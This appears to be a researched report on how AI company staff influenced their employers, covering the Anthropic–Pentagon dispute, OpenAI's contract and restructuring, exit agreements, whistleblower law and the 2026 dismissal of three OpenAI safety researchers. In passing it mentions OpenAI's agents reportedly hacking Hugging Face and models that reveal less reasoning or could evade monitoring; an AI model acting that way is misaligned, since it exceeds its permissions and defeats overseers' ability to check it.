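Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

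Two days after the government's filing, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader set of restrictions than the two prohibitions in the court's opinion. Anthropic had gone public the day before the interview at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so the company had evidently survived its refusal.

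### Letters from rival companies' staff

Employees of Google and OpenAI supported Anthropic in an open letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* quotes their request that the two companies' leaders "continue to refuse" permission to use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. This request was much narrower than that of the 2018 Maven letter, in which Google staff opposed any involvement in warfare technology. Google and OpenAI could have agreed to everything in the new letter and still supplied the military.

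Reports of the signature count differ because it rose quickly. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) gave more than 200 on 27 February. Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) gave 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI a day later, and reported that all were confirmed current employees, though some stayed publicly anonymous. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at almost a thousand.

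In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading US AI company would damage American competitiveness, Fortune (2026) reports. All signed in a personal capacity, including Jeff Dean, a senior figure at Google. His signature was a tacit endorsement, but Google still reached its own classified agreement with the Pentagon.

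### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI had dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024. According to *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it entered the Pentagon talks a day after Hegseth met Amodei. It reached an agreement on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline.

The company explained itself the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said the US military needs strong AI models because potential adversaries are adopting them, and that it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies. It had asked the government to offer every company the same terms and told officials that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk. It also set out three "red lines" against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring.

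The contract language OpenAI published is weaker than those red lines. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of term Anthropic had refused. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

OpenAI gave two replies to this worry. It said first that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. In the published excerpt, however, only the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has a version date, and the general phrase "Department policy" has none. OpenAI also said that it runs the models in the cloud with its own safeguards and does not install them on devices where they could power an autonomous weapon. This arrangement is a real obstacle, but it depends on OpenAI continuing to insist on it.

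Critics were not satisfied, and on 2 March OpenAI announced an amendment stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also agreed that the ban covers tracking people with commercially purchased personal data. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the earlier text had mentioned only "private information", which left out location and web browsing records that anyone can buy from data brokers. Altman had approached Michael about reworking the contract. In an internal post that he later shared on X, Altman told employees that the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

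The amendment closed a specific gap, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about data on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else. The amendment did not change the weapons clause. OpenAI also said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. Poulson points out in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI already had a $3.5 million contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, but the same officer has led both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency.

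Employees cannot check most of this because the full contract is not public. A document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says this was an early draft and that it rejected the phrase. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI's account may well be right, but employees who want to know what the company promised have to rely on that account.

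### Did Anthropic's researchers block a settlement?

Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon, which suggests a stronger kind of influence than a petition. By her account, this happened while the company was trying to settle after its clash with the administration, so it cannot explain the original refusal. If she is right, Anthropic's executives may have been willing to accept terms that their staff would not.

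But Curi gives the episode one sentence, without naming a source or saying who objected, to which terms, or whether a deal failed as a result. A deal also faced other obstacles, since Amodei had staked his own reputation on the two prohibitions and the Pentagon was demanding that he give them up. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reports that the lawsuits have made some relevant documents public, including emails between Amodei and Michael from before the clash. Those may help explain why the first talks failed, but showing what Anthropic's researchers did would require internal company messages from the later talks.

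### Comparing the two episodes

The evidence that staff influenced Google's 2018 decision meets most of the tests of causation. Greene defended Maven when the protest began, but about two months after the letter became public she announced that Google would not renew the contract. That decision closely matched the employees' first request. Greene's reported remark about the backlash is some evidence of her reasons, although journalists and academics were also part of that backlash. Microsoft and Amazon, which the signatories said were also involved in Maven, made no similar promise to leave.

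Staff at rival companies could not have caused Anthropic's stance, because Anthropic had set its limits and turned down Hegseth's demand before most of them signed. Anthropic's own researchers may have influenced the limits when the company first wrote them, but no public record shows this.

It is harder to judge whether staff influenced OpenAI's amendment. It came within days of the letter and dealt with surveillance, one of the letter's two subjects. Altman's internal post also shows that he felt he owed his employees an explanation. But he was answering thousands of questions from the public on X at the same time, and the most specific change, on commercially acquired data, matches the legal experts' criticism more closely than anything in the letter. Staff probably added to the pressure for an amendment, but there is little reason to think they were necessary for it.

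Staff pressure looks weaker still when the companies are compared. Google had about six times as many signatories as OpenAI, and xAI had no comparable campaign, yet all three agreed to put their models on classified networks. The company that refused was the one whose chief executive already held the view that the Google and OpenAI signatories wanted their own leaders to adopt. This fits McKean and King's finding that having liberal employees did not by itself make a company more likely to take a political stand.

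Case histories like these can show that employees are able to get a large AI company to give up a military contract, as happened with Maven, and how a concession can fail, as Google's pledge did. They can't show how often campaigns succeed, because these two are famous partly for being dramatic. They also can't show what Google would have done in 2018 if its staff had said nothing. It might have left Maven anyway once newspapers connected its name with drone strikes.

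The two cases also provide little evidence about lobbying, because neither group of signatories asked its company to support a bill. The Maven signatories asked for a company policy, and those who signed in 2026 asked their employers to maintain their position in negotiations. This limits what the campaigns could have achieved even if the companies had met every demand, because the clause on commercially acquired data applies only to OpenAI's systems. The Pentagon can still buy the same data and analyse it with another company's model unless that company's contract, or Congress, forbids it.

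## Staff letters over the control of OpenAI

Whoever controls an AI company decides what it lobbies for, so a dispute over control can matter more than one over a single contract. OpenAI has had two disputes over control. In November 2023, its employees helped overturn the board's decision to fire Sam Altman. In 2024 and 2025, former employees opposed a plan to remove the business from the board's control.

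OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors and capped their profits. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had a legal duty to put the mission ahead of investors' returns. Not For Private Gain (2025), an open letter about OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the company's 2019 announcement that all its investors and employees signed agreements putting its charter ahead of their financial stakes.

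### The November 2023 letter

The board fired Altman by four votes to none on Friday 17 November 2023. One of the four directors, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Piedmont Exedra (2026) reports that Sutskever testified about it in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Another director, Helen Toner, testified that the board had no single reason for firing Altman. Fortune (2026) quotes her as citing his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).

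A staff letter began circulating on Monday 20 November, and by the end of the day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97 percent) had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned along with Greg Brockman, who had left with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. Even if a hundred were false, most of the workforce would still have signed.

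Five days after the firing, the board voted to reinstate Altman, as the staff had wanted. Directors who had voted to fire him resigned, and the outgoing board formally appointed their successors. But Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. "I proposed mostly general business leaders," he testified, adding that he had not thought safety was the challenge (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*).

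### Why the board gave way within days

The employees could have moved to a new Microsoft company, for which Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers by 18 November, the day after the firing. He estimated the cost of hiring Altman and others at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that he acknowledged offering up to $29 billion. Even the lower figure comes to more than $30 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, though an equal split was very unlikely.

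The offer also made the threat of mass resignation more effective against a nonprofit board. Directors who owe their duty to a mission don't have to give way because the company would become worthless. According to the signatories, the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That position made some sense if the employees would scatter, but less sense if they all moved to Microsoft, where the same people would build the same systems under the same chief executive, at a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission.

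Toner's testimony supports this explanation. She said that Microsoft's offer had "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission and had made the employees' threats much more credible. Sutskever, who signed the staff letter, testified that he had feared the upheaval would destroy the company, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary". Both were recalling events from two and a half years earlier, and both may prefer to remember being forced to give in rather than having made a mistake. Still, decision-makers have rarely explained under oath why they gave in to AI company staff.

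The near-unanimity of the staff also mattered, because OpenAI could have survived losing a hundred people but would have had only 23 employees left if every signatory had quit. Signing became safer as the numbers rose. By Monday evening an employee who had not signed was probably more conspicuous than one who had, so the last few hundred signatures are weaker evidence of conviction than the first.

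Employees also had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt a planned sale of some of their shares to outside investors. An engineer with no opinion of Altman might have signed to save the sale, so the signatures don't show whether employees acted out of loyalty to him or concern about their shares.

Finally, the signatories were siding with management. Fortune (2023) lists Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who had served as interim chief executive over the weekend, among the signatories, and the remaining executives had already recommended that the board resign. Employees who oppose their boss and lose usually have to keep working for him. These employees would instead have jobs at Microsoft if they lost, and would work for Sam Altman, whom they had supported, if they won.

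The letter probably changed the outcome. Executives and investors had pressed the directors over the weekend without success, and the board reversed its decision within two days of the letter. However, Microsoft made its offer at almost the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each mattered. Toner's account suggests that the letter and the offer depended on each other, because employees could more credibly threaten to leave if they had jobs to go to, and the offer put pressure on the board only if employees would accept it. Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

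### The plan to end nonprofit control

According to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, investors reportedly objected to the nonprofit's control after the firing, and OpenAI began planning to end that control. The staff letter had therefore shown that the board was weak without making investors comfortable with it.

On 27 December, OpenAI (2024) set out its plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and fund charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

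OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it could raise under its unusual structure. Investors had insisted on the right to withdraw some of their money if it did not simplify that structure, and rivals could offer employees conventional shares. The argument is serious because a nonprofit that falls far behind its competitors may have little influence over how anyone builds AGI. Critics replied that OpenAI had never shown why attracting investors required ending nonprofit control. Their reply gained support when OpenAI later agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", as PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports.

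Former employees began objecting almost at once. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, worried that the PBC would become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that on 11 April 2025 twelve former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They argued that giving up control would "fundamentally violate" the nonprofit's mission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). The court refused the brief because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then at issue.

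Their next appeal, the Not For Private Gain letter, came less than two weeks later. It asked the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and charitable assets, to stop the restructuring. Both officials supervise charities and could act on the request. Ten of the signatories had worked at OpenAI, and others included Nobel laureates and law professors.

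On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. That October, after obtaining 20 concessions, the attorneys general agreed not to object to a revised restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the original plan with the outcome.

| What the April letter asked for | December 2024 plan | October 2025 structure |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control of the business | No | The nonprofit appoints the PBC's directors, and its safety committee can halt a model's release |
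| The mission ahead of profit | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general able to enforce the mission | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's powers and the 20 concessions |
| A cap on investors' profits | Not mentioned | No, but the nonprofit received 26 percent of the shares and a right to more if their value rises tenfold |
| The charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and help it | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation |
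| AGI to belong to the nonprofit | Not mentioned | No |

OpenAI cannot discard these terms as easily as Google discarded its weapons pledge. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. OpenAI must also give 21 days' notice before it changes the PBC's mission or gives up the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors. The notice period would give the state time to sue, but not the power to veto the change.

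Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" and that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The board tried to do so in November 2023 and failed within five days. That history supports his worry, because employees could threaten to leave again if the safety committee halted an important release. All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board when the restructuring took effect, so they would have to overrule a company they were helping to run.

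The settlement also did little about lobbying. In their April letter, the signatories complained that OpenAI had publicly supported AI regulation while privately lobbying against it, but none of their demands concerned lobbying. The duty to consider only the mission applies to safety and security decisions, and the later statement expresses regret that it does not explicitly extend to lobbying. The PBC's directors can probably still weigh shareholders' interests when they decide what to ask of legislators.

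### Former employees or the attorneys general?

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the former employees' two filings. Her office wrote in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that nonprofit control was one of her concerns from the start, and that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. As an elected official, Jennings has reason to claim credit, but OpenAI also cited talks with both offices when it announced the reversal. Unlike the former employees, who could not impose anything, the attorneys general could have gone to court.

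OpenAI also credited unnamed "civic leaders", who might include former staff, but many others had objected. A coalition of more than 50 California nonprofits and community groups opposed the plan, and Meta had urged Bonta to block it, according to The News International.

Management also had its own motive to strengthen the nonprofit. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. The Not For Private Gain statement mentions this report in a footnote. The report weakens any claim that the April letter forced the reversal, because it shows OpenAI was considering a stronger nonprofit two months before the former employees asked for one.

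The former employees may have had more effect on the details. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep the charter's promise to stop competing and assist another project, which the December plan had not mentioned. The attorneys general then secured the charter as the PBC's guiding principles, and a lawyer in Jennings's office called it "one of the key concessions that we got". This concession is a closer match to the letter than nonprofit control, which her office was already pursuing. But the charter had been public for years, so her lawyers could have found it on their own.

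The attorneys general were probably necessary for the reversal, but the former staff probably were not. The former employees gave the officials an informed account of each safeguard's purpose and public support for taking a hard line against one of California's most valuable companies. They note in their own statement that the attorneys general required most of the improvements.

### Acting with an executive and against one

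Unlike current employees, former employees can't threaten to leave. They have already used what Hirschman called exit, so they have only voice, and in the earlier inequality the company's loss from departures is zero for this group. They can make up for this by using their inside knowledge to persuade someone with legal power. They also have no job at the company to lose, though non-disparagement terms have kept some former OpenAI staff from criticising it.

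Current employees also had a financial reason to fight the board in 2023, because the dispute threatened the share sale. In 2024 their financial interests favored the company's plan, which promised a more conventional structure that OpenAI said would help it attract and keep staff who wanted shares. An employee who objected to the loss of nonprofit control would have been opposing her chief executive and possibly putting the value of her own pay at risk.

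Staff who shared their chief executive's goal got him back two days after their letter began circulating. But opponents of his restructuring waited ten months for a final settlement, relied on two states to negotiate it, and kept only some of the safeguards they had asked for.

But the 2023 signatories were current employees acting with an executive, while the 2025 signatories were former employees acting against one, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. A better test would be for most of OpenAI's current staff to oppose Altman over control of the company, with another employer ready to hire them. That employer would need a reason to want OpenAI more tightly controlled, whereas Microsoft's interest in 2023 was in keeping its $13 billion partner running.

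## Speech restrictions, dismissals and resignations

The twelve people who tried to file a brief against OpenAI's restructuring had all left the company. Their former colleagues' silence could mean that they liked the plan or that they wanted to protect their jobs and shares.

The number of signatures on a letter depends on how many employees agree with it and how many of those dare to sign. In a September 2026 post included in thezvi's commentary *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Jasmine Wang, who then worked on OpenAI's safety team, guessed that 8 to 10 percent of all employees at frontier AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. If only one in three supporters was willing to sign, then by her estimate 24 to 30 percent of employees agreed with it.

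Fear also distorts comparisons of signature counts over time. Google employees' 2026 letter against classified work drew far fewer signatures than the Maven letter, but the company had dismissed dozens of protesters in between, so the drop may partly reflect caution. Signature counts can also overstate support, as may have happened with the last few hundred employees to sign the November 2023 letter at OpenAI.

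### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them for life from criticising the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said his equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

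Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained the provision and had his signature on them. Within a week of her first article, OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticism, except where the ban applied to both sides.

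OpenAI's threat could deter criticism even if the company never carried it out. A former employee who criticised the company in 2023 risked losing most of her savings over a single public comment. The public record from before May 2024 therefore probably understates dissent at OpenAI.

The reversal came days after Piper exposed the terms and addressed exactly those terms, which is strong evidence that publicity caused it. But OpenAI gave up little by reversing, and it could do so without changing anything it asked of legislators.

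Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on researchers still at OpenAI who were trying to publish work on the risks of AGI, and that the company's "communications and lobbying wings" had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. This is one former employee's account, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. If he is right, policy staff were influencing what researchers said in public, which is the opposite of the influence staff letters are usually meant to have.

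### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat counted eleven current or former OpenAI researchers among them, plus one current and one former Google DeepMind researcher. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), about half withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The company had dropped its exit terms less than two weeks earlier, but these employees evidently did not yet feel safe giving their names.

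The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that bar criticism about risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. Support "a culture of open criticism", in which staff may discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
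4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

OpenAI had largely met the first request before the letter appeared. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees, and later in 2024 it published its policy on raising concerns. Anthropic removed non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements in July 2024, after outsiders criticised them. That October it promised in its safety policy not to use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and it let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously.

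These channels led mainly to the companies' own officers, whereas the signatories had wanted one that also reached regulators and an independent body. Google is not known to have announced a comparable change, and no frontier company is known to have accepted the fourth request. That request was always the hardest to grant because it would let employees publish their employer's secrets once they themselves judged that the internal process had failed.

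### Reporting, campaigning and leaking

A safety researcher who finds that her company's new model can evade monitoring could report this to California's attorney general, which would be a protected disclosure if she met the legal conditions. She could post that AI is dangerous and urge Congress to pass a bill, which is political speech. Or she could send the model's design documents to a reporter, which is a leak.

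Since January 2026, California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, has barred AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a danger, and from using contracts to stop them. The law covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's safety rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk by its scale, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident.

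Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a researcher sues over her dismissal and shows that her report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protection applies only to employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected illegality. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists, outside researchers or nonprofits. It therefore writes part of the second Right to Warn request into law, but none of the fourth.

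Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect workers who report security lapses or serious dangers to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. A worker who won her case could get her job back with double back pay. The bill went to committee and had not become law by October 2026. That month, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

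The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, but California law separately protects employees' political activities. Employers there may not control those activities or threaten to dismiss employees over them. Signing a petition to the US government would probably count as political activity. Federal labour law protects collective action over working conditions, but it less clearly covers a letter about human extinction.

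How employees protest also affects their legal protection. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers, by the organisers' count, after sit-ins at its offices over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings, while the organisers said some had been bystanders. An employee who signed a letter about the contract would have had a better legal case than one who occupied an office, but she may not have felt much safer, because Pichai told staff in a memo that Google was not a place to "debate politics".

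### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Staff who resign no longer face dismissal, their employer's main threat. Coxon resigned publicly on 8 September 2026 after three years building models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He urged researchers who stayed to "call for different conditions", and suggested that slowing the race might take formal agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances. Obsolete reports that his post had over 100 million views on X in a day.

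Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. An outsider can't check this, but some of his colleagues soon supported his warning under their own names. According to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. In Hirschman's terms, Coxon's exit prompted others to use their voice, although voice usually weakens when the most committed critics leave.

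Four days later, Amodei and Altman publicly supported pacing AI development. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In October, Anthropic announced such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

The timing suggests that Coxon may have had some influence, but the executives' response only loosely matched his demands. He had called for agreements between companies or a temporary ban, while executives offered favourable remarks and a promise of outside scrutiny. They also had other reasons to act that month. METR had just published its findings on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, in a report that Coxon himself called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". The report may have influenced the executives directly, as it did him.

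### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. They were Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

All three had recently posted on X about their alarm over AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* quotes a 10 September post in which Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that the company allowed him to say so.

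A week after the announcement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's safety committee and two other oversight bodies. They asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside auditors, keep its models open to monitoring, and set clear rules for working with external safety groups. OpenAI replied on 9 October that it agreed about monitoring and remained committed to outside assessors. It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, but did not say what the breach was.

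The Wall Street Journal later traced the dismissals to a leak investigation. Its report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, starts its account with a 1 September article in The Information. The article claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking, a subject related to the researchers' own work. Many current models write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and safety staff read that text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that writes down little of its reasoning is harder to check.

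OpenAI's security team suspected the three of passing design secrets to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom METR had contracted for the Hugging Face inquiry. Investigators asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them. The two sides still disagree about most of what led to the dismissals.

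| Disputed point | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with outsiders | The three broke clear policies on sensitive information | Talking to METR was Korbak's job, and Balesni had permission to talk to Greenblatt |
| Signal | Staff did not have approval to use it, but this was not the only reason | Korbak and Balesni say leaders cited the disappearing messages, which Korbak calls basic security practice |
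| Wang's access to an executive's email | The access itself was not a problem | OpenAI gave this as the reason; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
| The leak to The Information | OpenAI has not publicly identified the source | All three deny being the source, as does Greenblatt |
| Motive | "Not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" | Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety above its short-term interests |

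### Was the stated reason a pretext?

Wiblin thinks it probably was, because OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at the same moment, yet the reasons they say they heard were weak and differed from person to person. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak got his explanation only verbally. OpenAI also told her that it had found a pattern of misconduct, again without details.

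Critics also cite as a precedent OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that they were dismissed over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner says the main official reason was a memo he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi concluded that the claim of a leak was at best a pretext if Aschenbrenner's account is true and complete.

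But simultaneous meetings are also to be expected at the end of a single investigation. The dismissed researchers' letter says that 394 OpenAI employees signed the pacing petition, so if OpenAI had wanted to punish that view, it had hundreds of other employees to target. Investigators also questioned other employees. According to KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*, the BBC understood that the three had not lost their jobs for raising safety concerns, but the BBC named no source, and the information may have come from OpenAI. Even Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

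Both explanations could be partly true. OpenAI may have found real breaches of its rules but treated them more harshly than the same breaches by quieter employees. SB 53 is designed for disputes like this, because an employee does not have to show that the company invented its reason. Balesni had discussed his concerns about less transparent models with a board member and a senior executive. Those conversations might count as protected disclosures if he reasonably saw a catastrophic danger, but his messages to Greenblatt would not.

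Outsiders can't settle the question without OpenAI's evidence, and neither can most current employees. Some former employees spoke out, including Girish Sastry, who accused OpenAI of giving vague explanations and waiting for people to forget. No current employees had commented publicly when thezvi wrote about the case. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He has an interest in saying so, and current employees' silence could also mean that they trust management or are waiting for more facts. Whatever the motive for the dismissals, researchers who can't tell what their colleagues did wrong have reason to say less.

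### The case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to punish leaks. A competitor that learns the design of a leading model saves months of expensive experiments. Leaks also make a company less open internally. Balesni was able to post a proposal about monitoring in a Slack channel whose two dozen members included OpenAI's chief scientist. If managers expect such discussions to reach reporters, they will hold them in smaller groups, and they may exclude safety staff first.

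Leaks can also damage safety work more directly. Korbak and colleagues complained that the article in The Information had undermined their efforts to get rival companies to limit models that humans can't monitor. Anthropic tells employees to share information with METR but excludes several categories, including model architectures, because of the risk of leaks.

These arguments justify protecting secrets, but not a lifetime ban on criticism, which also covers opinions and facts that are already public. They are also strongest when employees know what the rule is. Anthropic's exclusions give its staff at least a rough guide to what they may tell an auditor, the kind of guidance the dismissed researchers wanted from OpenAI.

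On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, so the dismissals did not end that relationship, as the researchers had feared they would. Their letter probably did not prompt the agreements, since Altman had promised employee-level access in September and OpenAI linked the agreements to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes the arrangement as a welcome step that still falls short of Altman's promise.

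One of the four, Apollo Research, cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule guards against errors and rumours, but Apollo may have to take an employee's claim to OpenAI before publishing it, which could make the employee easier to identify. Wang had already said in October that she worried employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

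## Staff views and company positions on state AI bills

A bill is a better test of lobbying than a military contract or a dismissal, because a company can tell legislators in writing whether it supports a fixed text. Outsiders can then compare the company's position and its date with what its staff had said earlier. Congress had not passed a frontier AI safety law by November 2026, so the useful cases come from California, New York and Illinois.

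### SB 1047 in California

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 (2024) applied to AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used an exceptionally large amount of computing power. A developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. It would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, it would have needed an annual independent audit.

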